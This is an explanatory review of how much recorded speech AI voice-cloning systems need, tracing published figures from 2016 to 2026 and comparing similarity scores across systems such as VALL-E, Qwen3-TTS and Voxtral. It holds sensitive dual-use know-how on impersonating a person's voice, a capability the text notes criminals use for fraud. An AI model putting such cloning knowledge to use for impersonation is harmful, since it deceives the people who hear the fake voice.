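# How much recorded speech AI needs to clone a voice

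## What voice cloning needs from a recording, and how the amount fell

Voice cloning is text-to-speech that imitates a particular person. The user supplies text and a recording of the person speaking, and the software produces audio of that voice speaking the text. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) distinguishes cloning from ordinary text-to-speech, which reads text in a stock voice, and from voice conversion, which changes one person's speech to sound like another's. Companies use cloning for accessibility tools, virtual assistants and dubbing, and criminals use it for impersonation and fraud.

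The reference audio is the recording of the target speaker, which some papers call a prompt or an enrolled recording. If a system imitates a radio presenter from one sentence of a broadcast, that sentence is the reference audio. The system learned how text turns into sound from its training data, a much larger body of speech, usually by hundreds or thousands of other people. Headlines about "three seconds" refer only to the reference audio.

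Developers can clone a voice from reference audio in two ways. Fine-tuning, the older method, trains a model further on one speaker's recordings, which changes the numbers inside the network. A developer might take a model that already reads in 2,000 voices, train it for a few more minutes on ten sentences by a new reader, and store the altered model as that reader's clone. Zero-shot voice cloning leaves the model unchanged and uses only reference audio to imitate a speaker who was not in the training data. The same model can copy a teacher and then a taxi driver, given a clip of each.

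Azzuni and El Saddik (2025) note in *Voice Cloning* that some researchers use the term "voice cloning" only for work with small recordings, while others set no limit. They themselves cap "few-shot" cloning at five minutes of audio, because more is hard to obtain in real life.

### How researchers measure a copy

Voice cloning systems can produce a voice from almost any length of reference audio, so the useful measure is how closely that voice matches the original speaker's. Researchers test this with both listeners and software.

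For the similarity opinion score, listeners hear two recordings and rate how alike the voices are, usually from 1 to 5, and researchers average the ratings. *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) reports such ratings for real speech as well as for clones. Two real recordings of the same person scored 4.67, two people of the same gender 2.25, and two people of different genders 1.15. A clone that scores 3 is therefore closer to the score for a same-gender stranger than to the score for the same person, so a 3 does not mean the voices are 60 per cent alike.

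Machine ratings start from a speaker embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers that summarises how a voice sounds. The network that Jia and colleagues built at Google reduces a clip of any length to 256 numbers and produces similar embeddings for clips of the same person. The speaker similarity score is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, a and b, calculated as a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖), and ranges from -1 to 1. Google's clones scored above 0.6 against real recordings of their targets.

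Speaker verification software checks whether a recording comes from a claimed speaker, for example when a bank checks that a caller is the customer they claim to be. Researchers often summarise its mistakes as an equal error rate, which is the rate at the setting where wrong acceptances and wrong rejections are equally common. When they run the software on clones, a low rate means that the clones match their targets and not other people.

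Word error rate measures the clarity of generated speech as the share of words that speech recognition gets wrong. One wrong word in twenty gives a rate of 5 per cent. The rate doesn't measure likeness, because a clone can be perfectly clear and sound nothing like its target.

Newer systems such as Microsoft's VALL-E use a neural audio codec, a network that compresses sound into a sequence of discrete codes and turns the codes back into sound. VALL-E generates speech as a sequence of these codes.

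### The published lengths

Older speech synthesis systems stitched together recorded fragments of speech, and developers had to build a new database of recordings to personalise one, as Sun and colleagues recount. Neural networks did not reduce the amount of speech needed at first. In *Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples*, Arık, Chen and colleagues (2018) put the training data for a single-speaker neural model at about 20 hours. For a model that shares one network among 108 speakers, they put it at about 20 minutes per speaker. Less speech is needed from each speaker because the network learns how English text sounds from all of them together, and uses each speaker's own recordings only to learn what is distinctive about that speaker.

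Adobe's VoCo also needed twenty minutes of recorded speech, according to *Baidu can clone your voice after hearing just a minute of audio* (Gent, 2018). Adobe demonstrated VoCo, an audio editor that could add words the speaker had never said, in November 2016. It never released the software, so the figure is based on a stage demonstration.

Lyrebird, a start-up in Montreal, brought the figure down to a minute in April 2017. On its website, quoted by Chen in *Lyrebird.ai is a new site*, the company said it could work from "as little as one minute of audio recording" and compute a "unique key" for the voice, apparently a speaker embedding. Launch coverage such as The Next Web's *Eerie tech promises to copy anyone's voice from just 1 minute* (2017) repeated the one-minute figure. The co-founder Alexandre de Brébisson was more careful in Scientific American's *New AI Tech Can Mimic Any Voice*,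 saying that more data would still help but that a minute captured a lot of a voice because "different voices share a lot of information". Timo Baumann, a speech researcher at Carnegie Mellon University who was not involved with the company, heard a buzz and a faint robotic sheen in the samples, and said they lacked the breaths and lip sounds of real speech.

In March 2020, a pseudonymous researcher launched 15.ai, a free website that offered the voices of fictional characters. The name refers to its creator's claim that 15 seconds of audio were enough to clone a voice. But for the site's best-known voices, from the cartoon *My Little Pony*, the creator could draw on thousands of lines that fans had trimmed, cleaned and transcribed, so those voices were probably not cloned from only 15 seconds of audio.

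OpenAI's *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024) gave the same length for Voice Engine, a model first developed in late 2022 that works from a single 15-second sample. The announcement describes the voices as realistic but gives no similarity scores. It also reports that doctors restored the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour using audio from a school project video, so the sample need not come from a studio.

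Microsoft presented VALL-E in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (2023), and the follow-up paper *VALL-E 2* (2024) reports that the original system needs a 3-second recording. Two 2026 releases, Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS and Mistral's Voxtral TTS, have the same stated requirement.

The table sorts these figures by their basis. A tested length is the amount of speech researchers used to build voices that they then assessed. An accepted minimum is the shortest recording a developer says its system will take, regardless of how good the resulting voice is. A publicity claim comes from a demonstration, a website or an announcement.

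| Year | System | Speech from the target | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Adobe VoCo | 20 minutes | Publicity claim |
| 2017 | Single-speaker neural models | about 20 hours | Tested length (training from scratch) |
| 2017 | Multi-speaker model, 108 voices | about 20 minutes each | Tested length (training from scratch) |
| 2017 | Lyrebird | 1 minute | Publicity claim |
| 2018 | Baidu's cloning system | 1 to 100 clips of a few seconds | Tested length |
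| 2018 | Google's cloning system | about 5 seconds; 1 to 10 tried | Tested length |
| 2020 | 15.ai | 15 seconds | Publicity claim |
| 2023 | VALL-E | 3 seconds | Tested length |
| 2024 | OpenAI Voice Engine | 15 seconds | Publicity claim |
| 2026 | Qwen3-TTS | 3 seconds | Accepted minimum |
| 2026 | Voxtral TTS | 3 seconds | Accepted minimum |

The numbers do not fall steadily, because both 15-second claims came after Google had published results with five seconds of speech and with one second. Plotting the column as a single curve would mix laboratory measurements with advertising.

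### Baidu's comparison of fine-tuning with a speaker encoder

Arık and colleagues at the Chinese search company Baidu tried both cloning methods on the same speakers. Both methods start with one multi-speaker model, which they trained on LibriSpeech, a collection of 820 hours of audiobook readings by 2,484 people. The model f produces speech from a text t, using weights W that all speakers share and an embedding e that belongs to one speaker. Training adjusts W and all the embeddings together to reduce a loss L, the difference between the generated audio and the real recording a. The trained model can read any text, but only in the voices of those 2,484 people.

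To add a voice by fine-tuning, the team took a few transcribed recordings of a new speaker and resumed training. In one version, they froze W and searched only for the embedding e that minimises L(f(t; W, e), a), fitting 128 numbers. In the other, they adjusted W as well, fitting about 25 million numbers. This makes it much easier for the model to match the voice but also to memorise the few sentences it is trained on, so they stopped training early. Fitting the whole model took between half a minute and five minutes per voice. Fitting the embedding alone needed many more training steps and took about eight hours.

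The speaker encoder removes the need for the search. It is a second network that predicts e directly from the reference audio in a few seconds, without a transcript. This is effectively zero-shot cloning, though it was not called that. When the team trained the encoder and the speech model together from the start, the encoder drifted towards an average voice, which keeps the loss low across all speakers. (Sun and colleagues describe a similar pull towards the population average as a lasting weakness of speech generators.) The team therefore trained the speech model first, kept the embeddings it had learned for its own speakers, and then trained the encoder to reproduce those embeddings from clips of the same people. For a new speaker, the encoder gives each clip a weight and merges the clips into one embedding. Longer clips tended to get larger weights.

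Listeners then compared the clones with real recordings on a scale of 1 to 4 instead of the usual 1 to 5. The cloned speakers came from VCTK, a collection of recordings of English speakers with various accents.

| Voice | One clip | Ten clips |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, embedding only | 2.66 | 2.95 |
| Fine-tuning, whole model | 2.59 | 3.16 |
| Speaker encoder | 2.48 | 2.85 |
| Real recordings, different speakers | 1.52 | 1.52 |
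| Real recordings, same speaker | 3.91 | 3.91 |

With one clip, the three methods scored too closely to tell apart, given margins of error of about 0.1. Fine-tuning the whole model closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the scores for a different speaker and the same speaker. With ten clips, it closed 69 per cent and the encoder closed 56 per cent. The clones fooled software more easily than people. Gent reports that those made from ten clips fooled a voice recognition system more than 95 per cent of the time. Listeners rated the clones' naturalness between about 2.3 and 3.2 out of 5, against 4.66 for real speech. The underlying speech model scored only 2.61 before any cloning.

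Arık and colleagues report the number of clips they used but not how long each one was. Baidu Research described the clips in a blog post as sentences of a few seconds. The team told Gent that none exceeded five seconds, and Vice gave 3.7 seconds for a one-clip demonstration. A chart in the paper's appendix has an axis that runs to eight seconds, so some clips may have been longer than five. Jia and colleagues, who used the same VCTK collection, report a median recording of 3.3 seconds, or 1.8 after they cut the silence at either end. A clip was therefore typically three or four seconds long, and ten came to roughly half a minute.

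### Google's test from one second to ten

Jia and colleagues built their system from three separately trained networks. They trained the first, a speaker encoder, for speaker verification rather than speech production. It learned from 36 million short utterances by 18,000 people, without transcripts. The training loss pulled embeddings of the same person's clips together and pushed those of different people apart. Given reference audio, the encoder computes an embedding for every 0.8-second window, each overlapping the next by half, and averages them.

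The second network, the synthesiser, turns text into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. The team attached the speaker embedding to the synthesiser's internal representation of the text at every step. Engineers call this conditioning, and it means that changing the embedding changes the voice even when the text stays the same. The third network, a vocoder, converts the spectrogram into sound. It never receives the embedding directly, so all the information the clone has about the target's voice comes through those 256 numbers.

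The synthesiser follows a design called Tacotron 2. Tacotron 2 had failed to produce intelligible speech when it was trained from scratch on 24 minutes of recordings of a single speaker. Once the network was trained on recordings of many other people, it needed only a few seconds of a new voice to produce speech resembling it.

The team used one utterance of about five seconds per speaker for their main tests. They also tested different lengths with 11 VCTK speakers excluded from the synthesiser's training.

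| Reference audio | 1 s | 2 s | 3 s | 5 s | 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity opinion score (1 to 5) | 2.85 | 3.17 | 3.31 | 3.28 | 3.18 |
| Naturalness (1 to 5) | 4.28 | 4.26 | 4.18 | 4.20 | 4.16 |
| Equal error rate | 17.28% | 11.30% | 10.80% | 10.46% | 11.50% |

Most of the gain in likeness came from lengthening the clip from one second to two. There was no gain after three seconds, and ten-second clips did slightly worse than three-second clips with listeners and slightly worse than five-second clips with the verification software. Naturalness hardly changed with length. Jia and colleagues think shorter clips sounded slightly more natural because they resemble the short utterances used to train the synthesiser.

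They attribute the plateau to the embedding. It consists of only 256 numbers, and once a few seconds of speech have fixed those reasonably well, more audio can add little. They argue that developers have to fine-tune the model itself to benefit from more speech. Baidu's results support this. In a second experiment, Arık and colleagues used up to 100 clips with a speech model trained on only 84 people. Adjusting only the embedding gave similarity scores of 2.42 with one clip and 2.37 with 100, while adjusting the whole model raised the score from 2.55 to 3.14. The plateau at five seconds therefore reflects the limits of systems that reduce a voice to a small embedding, and does not show that five seconds of speech capture everything about a voice.

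The similarity score levelled off at 3.28, between "moderately similar" and "very similar" on the listeners' scale, and less than halfway from a stranger of the same gender (2.25) to the actual person (4.67). The clones had the right gender, pitch and resonances but lost finer habits of rhythm and intonation. They also reproduced accents less well, because the encoder had learned from North American speech and most of the VCTK speakers are British. When Jia and colleagues registered ten real audiobook readers and their ten clones as twenty separate voices, the verification software distinguished them with an equal error rate of only 2.86 per cent. They concluded that the clones resembled the real speakers but could be told apart from them.

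Training the encoder on more speakers improved this system's clones, whereas more reference audio would not have helped. With audiobook readers as targets, the similarity score was 2.43 when the encoder had learned from 2,400 speakers, 2.54 with 8,400 and 3.03 with 18,000. The collections differed in more than size, so the number of speakers may not account for the whole increase. The result still fits de Brébisson's explanation of why Lyrebird needed only a minute of audio, and it suggests that training on other people's recordings reduced the amount needed from the target.

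### Seconds arrived in 2018

The requirement had dropped from minutes to seconds by 2018, though the change is commonly dated to VALL-E in 2023. In 2018, Vice reported a "pretty believable" clone made from 3.7 seconds of audio, and Jia and colleagues at Google routinely used five seconds and also tried one. They cite a third group, Nachmani and co-workers, who that year adapted the VoiceLoop system to work with short recordings without transcripts. The original VoiceLoop had needed tens of minutes of transcribed speech for good results.

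These systems worked from a few seconds of speech, but listeners found the voices they produced only moderately similar to the target. Since the recordings could hardly get any shorter, later progress has to be judged by how good a copy a system can make from those few seconds.

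## The case that a few seconds are enough

Developers of newer systems argue that a few seconds of reference audio are enough because the model has learned almost everything else it needs from other people's speech. Three seconds of speech contain seven or eight words, too few to include every sound of English. But a model trained on thousands of speakers has learned how many kinds of voices pronounce the missing sounds, where they pause and how their pitch moves, so it needs the reference audio only to determine which kind of voice to produce.

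Chengyi Wang, Sanyuan Chen and colleagues at Microsoft argued in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* that their model, VALL-E, can clone a voice from a few seconds of speech. They took the idea from text models such as GPT-3, which improved with more training text and can pick up a new task from examples in their input, without further training. VALL-E treats the reference audio as such an example and continues it.

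### VALL-E step by step

VALL-E relies on EnCodec, an existing neural audio codec that divides sound into 75 frames a second and describes each frame with eight codes. Each code refers to one of 1,024 entries in a learned table. The first code gives a rough version of the frame, so it carries broad properties such as the speaker's identity. Each later code adds fine detail by correcting some of the remaining error. Three seconds of reference audio become 225 frames, or 1,800 codes.

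Google's 2018 system reduced a clip of any length to 256 numbers. VALL-E instead uses the clip's audio codes directly, so the copy can keep the clip's emotion and room echo.

Suppose the speaker in the clip says "we walked down to the harbour", and the user wants the same voice to say "the train leaves at nine".

1. The software converts both sentences into phonemes, the basic sounds of a language, and joins them into one sequence. VALL-E therefore needs a transcript of the reference audio, which Google's system did not.
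2. The first network receives the phonemes, followed by the 225 first-layer codes of the clip. It predicts the next code, adds it to the sequence and repeats. The clip's codes already cover the harbour sentence, so the continuation is the train sentence. If that takes two seconds to say, the network produces 150 codes.
3. The second network fills in the other seven layers, one layer at a time but all 150 frames at once. It has access to the phonemes, all 1,800 codes of the clip and the layers already finished.
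4. EnCodec turns the resulting 150 × 8 = 1,200 codes into sound.

In symbols, x stands for the phonemes, R for the codes of the reference audio, R₁ for their first layer, and cⱼ for layer j of the new speech:

p(c₁, …, c₈ | x, R) = p(c₁ | x, R₁) × ∏ⱼ₌₂…₈ p(cⱼ | c₁, …, cⱼ₋₁, x, R)

The first network learned by predicting the next code in stretches of audiobook 10 to 20 seconds long. This trained it to clone voices, because the start of each recording is a sample of the voice in the rest. For the second network, the team used a random three-second segment of the same recording as the reference. The developers therefore chose the three-second length for training, and they do not present it as a threshold they discovered.

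*Confucius4-TTS* (2026), a later system that can clone with or without a transcript, credits VALL-E with establishing this method of continuing a transcribed clip.

### 60,000 hours of other people's speech

Wang and colleagues trained VALL-E on LibriLight, a collection of 60,000 hours of English audiobooks by about 7,000 readers. They reported that earlier systems used 600 hours or fewer, often recorded in studios, though Baidu's 2018 model used 820. LibriLight has no transcripts, so the team produced them with speech recognition and accepted the errors, which let them train on about a hundred times as much speech as most earlier systems.

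The number of speakers cannot be the whole explanation. Google's speaker encoder learned from 18,000 people, more than twice as many as VALL-E. But Google's synthesiser, the part that produces speech, learned from at most about 1,200 speakers, while VALL-E's speech-generating networks learned from all 7,000.

Two experiments show that the system can learn to speak clearly from its training data, but both of its networks need the reference clip to match the target's voice. When the team withheld the clip from the first network but still gave it to the second, the speaker similarity score fell from 0.585 to 0.236. The word error rate stayed at 5.9 per cent, so the speech was just as clear but sounded much less like the target. In the other experiment, the team gave the second network correct first-layer codes taken from real speech. The similarity score was 0.732 with the clip and 0.541 without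 it.

### How close the copies came

The main test used 40 readers from LibriSpeech, none of them in the training data. For each sentence, the team cut a three-second sample from another recording by the same reader. VALL-E scored 0.580 for speaker similarity, against 0.337 for YourTTS, the best earlier zero-shot system. Pairs of real recordings by the same person scored 0.754, so VALL-E closed 58 per cent of the gap between YourTTS and real speech. Its word error rate was 5.9 per cent, lower than YourTTS's 7.7 but well above the 2.2 for real recordings. Some words were unclear, missing or repeated.

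The listening tests also used three-second clips. Only six people rated similarity.

| Similarity opinion score (1 to 5) | LibriSpeech, 40 speakers | VCTK, 60 speakers |
|---|---|---|
| YourTTS | 3.45 | 3.70 |
| VALL-E | 4.38 | 3.81 |
| Real recordings | 4.5 | 4.29 |

On LibriSpeech, VALL-E scored within 0.12 of real recordings, with a margin of error of 0.10 on each score. On VCTK, which has varied accents, it scored 0.48 below real recordings. It beat YourTTS only narrowly there, though YourTTS had the advantage of training on 49 of the 60 speakers.

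Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker result to their data, which has few accented speakers and consists mostly of people reading aloud. This fits their theory, since a model can't select a kind of voice that is rare in its training data. It also limits the claim, because three seconds may be enough only for people who sound like those in the data.

In 2018, Google's clones scored 3.03 on LibriSpeech, against 4.33 for real recordings. That gap of 1.30 points shrank to 0.12 in Microsoft's test, but the two tests differ too much for an exact comparison. Google used ten speakers and clips of about five seconds, had one person rate each pair, and told raters to ignore audio quality. Microsoft used 40 speakers, shorter clips and different raters, who may have applied the scale differently. Microsoft's 0.93-point lead over YourTTS is stronger evidence of progress because both systems were rated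 in the same test.

In 2024, *VALL-E 2* claimed "human parity". Twenty listeners rated its LibriSpeech clones 4.61 for similarity, compared with 4.13 for real recordings of the same people. The system made these clones from whole utterances of four to ten seconds, so the result does not support the three-second figure.

Listeners probably rated the clones as more similar to the speaker than real speech because they compared each voice with the reference recording. A system that reproduces the mood and acoustics of that recording can match it more closely than the same person speaking on another occasion. Speaker verification software gave the opposite order, scoring the clones at 0.643 and real speech at 0.779.

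### The systems of 2026

Wang and colleagues predicted that larger models and more data could leave zero-shot cloning "almost solved". Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS tests that prediction. Its developers trained it on more than five million hours of speech in ten languages, over 80 times as much as was used for VALL-E. In *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) advertise "3-second voice cloning". The system can work from a speaker embedding or, like VALL-E, continue a transcribed clip. They say the second method preserves rhythm and intonation better.

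Hu and colleagues compared their system with commercial systems from MiniMax and ElevenLabs. The larger of the two versions built on their newer codec scored higher than both on speaker similarity in all ten languages, with scores from 0.714 in French to 0.817 in Italian and Portuguese. In English it scored 0.775, against 0.756 for MiniMax and 0.613 for ElevenLabs. They do not give the length of the reference audio in these tests, so the scores can't confirm the three-second claim.

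Most developers now also report results on the Seed-TTS test set, a public collection of English and Chinese clips. The table gives English results collected in *Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS* (Xiang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) and in *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Chinese retailer JD.com. Neither report gives the length of the clips.

| Voice | Speaker similarity score | Word error rate |
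|---|---|---|
| Real recordings | 0.734 | 2.14% |
| F5-TTS (2024) | 0.670 | 2.00% |
| Seed-TTS (2024) | 0.762 | 2.25% |
| Qwen3-TTS (2026) | 0.717 | 1.24% |
| JoyAI-Voice 2.0 (2026) | 0.739 | 1.27% |
| Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS (2026) | 0.762 | 1.54% |
| dots.tts (2026) | 0.771 | 1.30% |
| FireRedTTS3 (2026) | 0.772 | 1.64% |

VALL-E's clones scored well below real speech on similarity and had more than twice as many word errors. All the 2026 systems in the table produce fewer word errors than real recordings, and all except Qwen3-TTS also score higher than real recordings on similarity.

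However, the similarity scores probably overstate how much the clones sound like the real speakers. *JoyAI-Voice 2.0* and Xiang and colleagues both rewarded their models during training for raising a speaker similarity score, so the models learned to score well with this kind of software. The ranking also depends on which verification network does the scoring. The network used for the table ranks dots.tts above Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS, but a second network gives dots.tts 0.792 and Qwen-Audio-3.0-TTS 0.815. A score above 0.734 therefore does not show that listeners would mistake the clone for the person.

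Listeners have evaluated Voxtral TTS, a text-to-speech model from the French company Mistral. It accepts 3 to 30 seconds of reference audio and needs no transcript. Its codec converts each second of audio into 12.5 frames of 37 codes, so a three-second clip becomes roughly 1,400 codes. One code in each frame mainly represents what the speaker is saying, and the other 36 represent how it sounds. A network adapted from one of Mistral's text models predicts the speech-content codes in sequence, and a smaller network generates the other 36 in each frame by refining random noise in eight steps.

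In *Voxtral TTS*, Liu, Tacnet and colleagues (2026) asked native speakers of nine languages to compare Voxtral's voice clones with those of ElevenLabs Flash v2.5, without telling them which was which. The speakers preferred Voxtral's clones in 68.4 per cent of cases. The rate was 87.8 per cent in Spanish, 60.8 per cent in English and 49.4 per cent in Dutch.

This result is weaker evidence of likeness than it first appears, because raters also judged naturalness and expressiveness, so a more pleasant voice could win over a more faithful one. The test used high-quality recordings of only two speakers per language. It also left out ElevenLabs v3, which Liu and colleagues found did better than Flash with human raters elsewhere. They describe the reference audio only as "short", though they used ten-second clips when measuring the system's speed.

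Voxtral's copies did come closer to their targets than Flash's when measured by software, with speaker similarity scores of 0.628 and 0.413 on the Seed-TTS set. Those scores can't be compared with the ones in the table because they come from a different verification network.

### How much of this is due to training data

Developers often explain differences in similarity by the scale of the training data. *CosyVoice 3* (2025) attributes its shortfall against Seed-TTS mainly to differences in speaker variety and data volume, but its developers had not yet trained a larger version to check this. *ImageTTS* (2026) offers somewhat better evidence, because its developers reran rival systems under one procedure. Systems trained on much more than 100,000 hours did well overall, and Qwen3-TTS led on most measures, but the systems differed in design as well as in training data.

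The table shows that the amount of training data alone does not determine how closely a cloned voice matches the original. Of the 2026 systems listed, Qwen3-TTS has the lowest similarity score despite training on five million hours of speech, and JoyAI-Voice 2.0 has the second lowest despite training on millions of hours. *FireRedTTS3* (2026) attributes its high score partly to avoiding discrete codes, which discard some of the detail in a voice. *ImageTTS* attributes its weaker similarity to a component borrowed from an image generator, which loses information about the speaker.

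In Google's 2018 comparison of speaker encoders, similarity rose with the number of training speakers, which is still more direct evidence for scale than any of these rankings. VALL-E changed both the amount of data and the design, so it's unclear how much each contributed to its lead over YourTTS. More training data probably explains much of the progress since 2018, but by 2026 the way a system represents sound seems to matter at least as much for likeness.

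### Below three seconds

Mistral's *Text to Speech* documentation says Voxtral can clone a voice from "as little as 2–3 seconds", slightly less than the minimum in the company's paper. The documentation gives no test result for two seconds.

Other developers have tested clips that short. *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026) reports a similarity opinion score of 3.87 for VCTK speakers with two seconds of reference audio, against 4.02 with the six seconds used in its main tests. Each score has a margin of error of about 0.1, so the loss is small and uncertain. In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026), researchers tried clips from about one second upwards. Speaker similarity dropped sharply below two seconds and did not improve noticeably beyond four. They suspect that as clips get very short, the speaker encoder fails before the speech generator does.

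Two seconds of speech can therefore produce a recognisable copy in at least some systems, though one second is too little for a good one. Developers may recommend a longer clip than their software requires. *Alania-2* (2026), a Turkish system released in November, accepts three seconds, but the recommended length is 20 to 30.

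## The case that longer recordings still give a better copy

A system advertised as needing only three seconds of speech may still be able to use more. Most researchers who have varied the length of the reference audio since 2023 have found that longer clips give closer copies. The improvement stopped at four seconds in one system but continued until at least 24 in another. The results also differ between the sound of a voice, which stays fairly constant from one sentence to the next, and a person's manner of speaking (pace, pauses, emphasis and intonation), which changes with mood and occasion.

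### The sound of the voice

VALL-E is known for cloning voices from three-second clips, but *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* also tested it on longer ones. The paper used clips of 3, 5 and 10 seconds from 108 VCTK speakers and calculated a speaker similarity score between each clip and the resulting speech. It also scored speech from the older YourTTS and real recordings of the same people. Each percentage in the table is a system's score divided by the score for real speech.

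| Speaker similarity score | 3 s | 5 s | 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALL-E | 0.382 (70%) | 0.423 (72%) | 0.484 (78%) |
| YourTTS | 0.357 (65%) | 0.377 (64%) | 0.394 (64%) |
| Real recordings | 0.546 | 0.591 | 0.620 |

Scores for real recordings also rise with clip length, even though the voices are no more alike. A longer clip gives a steadier speaker embedding, which makes any match easier to detect. Dividing each system's score by the real-speech score roughly removes this effect. VALL-E still improves after this adjustment, from 70 to 78 per cent of the real-speech score, but YourTTS, which works from a speaker embedding, does not.

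The result is less clear for the 11 speakers who were not in YourTTS's training data. VALL-E scored 0.389, 0.380 and 0.414 on them, or 74, 68 and 71 per cent of the scores for real speech. None of the 108 speakers were in VALL-E's training data, so for VALL-E these 11 are only a smaller sample, and the uneven scores may be due to chance.

Later researchers avoided the measurement problem by scoring clones against a separate recording of the speaker. Turetzky and Adi did this with 400 YouTube recordings in *What Makes a Good Audio Prompt for Zero-Shot TTS?* (2026). They cut ten 3-second clips, six 5-second clips and three 10-second clips from the same 30 seconds of each recording. They used each clip to generate five sentences, three times each, and compared the results with other utterances by the same person. They tested the smaller version of Qwen3-TTS and two other open systems, Chatterbox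 and F5-TTS.

| Average speaker similarity score | 3 s | 5 s | 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS | 0.556 | 0.604 | 0.650 |
| Chatterbox | 0.522 | 0.573 | 0.622 |
| F5-TTS | 0.538 | 0.603 | 0.663 |

This is the strongest evidence that three seconds is not enough for the best copy, because the test was large and three differently built systems all improved. One of them was Qwen3-TTS, which Alibaba advertises for "3-second voice cloning". Longer clips also reduced the word error rate, from 6.2 to 4.7 per cent for F5-TTS and from 4.3 to 4.0 for Qwen3-TTS. However, the comparison utterances came from the same videos as the clips, so some of the gain may come from a closer copy of the room and microphone.

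*RSE-TTS* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 24 seconds. Its system generates speech after compressing the reference audio and its transcript into eight vectors of 768 numbers each. For each of 30 speakers, the researchers took roughly the first 3, 6, 12 and 24 seconds of one recording, generated the same four sentences from each excerpt and scored them against a different recording. The average similarity score rose from 0.378 at 3 seconds to 0.448 at 6, 0.518 at 12 and 0.569 at 24. Each doubling up to 12 seconds added 0.07, and the last added 0.05. All 30 speakers gained from the 24-second excerpt.

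RSE-TTS also uses an ordinary speaker embedding, which the team always computed from the full 24 seconds so that only the eight vectors would vary between excerpts. The three-second clones therefore used some information from the longer recording. A user with only three seconds of speech would probably get a worse result than 0.378.

*Alania-2*, PatientDesk AI's report on its Turkish system, tested four speakers with reference clips of 5 to 120 seconds. Similarity rose from 0.56 at 5 seconds to between 0.64 and 0.67 at 20 to 30 seconds. But at 60 seconds the speech broke down, and speech recognition got 47 per cent of the characters wrong. At 120 seconds it got 90 per cent wrong.

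In other systems, similarity levelled off much sooner. Listeners gave *MambaVoiceCloning* a similarity opinion score of 3.94 with four seconds of reference audio, 4.02 with six and 4.03 with eight. In the text-to-audio-video system, which generates speech and video together, similarity stopped improving at about four seconds.

### Why the plateaus differ

Extra speech can improve a copy only if information from it reaches the network that generates the voice. MambaVoiceCloning turns each moment of the clip into a list of numbers, then averages the lists into one. Adding two seconds to a six-second clip barely changes the average. Google's 2018 system, whose results levelled off at about three seconds, also used an average. VALL-E keeps every frame, so a ten-second clip supplies 6,000 codes, compared with 1,800 from a three-second clip.

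RSE-TTS shows that a fixed-size summary doesn't have to cause an early plateau. For a clip of any length, its eight vectors hold 6,144 numbers, 24 times as many as Google's embedding. The network that produces them was trained through speech generation, whereas Google's encoder was trained only to tell speakers apart.

The length of the clips used in training may matter too. The text-to-audio-video system was trained with reference clips of 1.2 to 4 seconds, and its plateau at four seconds matches the longest of them. Training length isn't a strict limit, because one of VALL-E's two networks trained only with three-second references and VALL-E still improved at ten. But it may help explain why Alania-2 failed with a minute of audio, since the real speech collected for its training came in segments with a median length of 9.9 seconds.

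The useful length of a clip also depends on how the system uses it. Alania-2 can continue a transcribed recording, as VALL-E does, or take only the voice from the audio and ignore the words. When it continued clips of 20 seconds or more, it skipped about half of every text. The figures above come from the voice-only method, which stayed stable with clips of up to 30 seconds. Ma and colleagues point out that unusual pauses and transcript errors in a clip can disrupt continuation, and a longer clip can contain more of both.

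Some of the disagreement probably comes from the measurements. The listener scores for MambaVoiceCloning have a margin of error of 0.09, so they would not show a small gain between six and eight seconds. Software detects smaller differences, including some that people might never notice.

### Fine-tuning with minutes of speech

Jia and colleagues argued in 2018 that developers would have to fine-tune a model to benefit from more than a few seconds of speech. The gains up to 24 seconds show that this is no longer strictly true, but fine-tuning still produces closer copies. PatientDesk offers fine-tuning to customers who have one to five minutes of speech, and trains a small add-on to the model in about two minutes. For four speakers, the fine-tuned clones averaged 0.77 for similarity, compared with 0.65 for zero-shot clones of the same people. That gain is slightly larger than the gain from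 lengthening a zero-shot clip from 5 seconds to 30.

More speech did not always help. One speaker's clone scored 0.72 after fine-tuning on 78 seconds of speech but 0.68 after fine-tuning on 580 seconds. The developers suspect that, at this scale, using training and test speech from the same recording session matters more than length. The result comes from a single speaker, so it is weak evidence about length.

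### Manner of speaking

A short clip captures how someone spoke on one occasion, and clones follow it closely. Ma and colleagues recorded people reading the same passage normally, quickly, slowly and in a high voice, then generated the same new sentences from each version. The generated speech was 7 per cent shorter when cloned from fast readings than from normal ones, and 13 per cent longer when cloned from slow readings. High-pitched readings raised the clone's pitch by six semitones, or half an octave. If the only available clip is of a person in a hurry, the clone will probably always talk too fast.

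Longer recordings could solve this by showing how a person usually speaks. Chen, Xu and colleagues tested this idea in *Long-Prompt Zero-Shot TTS* (2026) with LPTTS, a system built on Qwen3-TTS that accepts up to 30 minutes of reference audio. LPTTS works in three steps.

1. It divides the recording into chunks of up to 30 seconds and compresses each one.
2. It combines the chunks into 32 vectors. Eight summarise the speaker's manner overall, and 24 draw on the parts of the recording most relevant to the new text.
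3. It feeds these vectors into Qwen3-TTS, whose own speaker encoder still supplies the sound of the voice.

Selecting relevant parts makes sense because people tend to say similar sentences in similar ways. When the team compared utterances by the same speaker, those with similar wording were closer in rhythm and intonation than random ones 63 per cent of the time.

The team tested 37 Chinese and English speakers, with a real recording of every test sentence for comparison. They kept the model fixed and lengthened the reference audio from 30 seconds to 30 minutes. The cloned speech's rate, emphasis and intonation moved closer to the real recordings overall, though not steadily, and were typically closest at about ten minutes. Similarity in the sound of the voice hardly changed.

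That result is flat partly because of the design, in which the long recording mainly informs the manner of speaking and a separate encoder handles the sound. The shortest recording tested was 30 seconds, so the result doesn't contradict the gains that Ma and colleagues found between 3 and 24 seconds.

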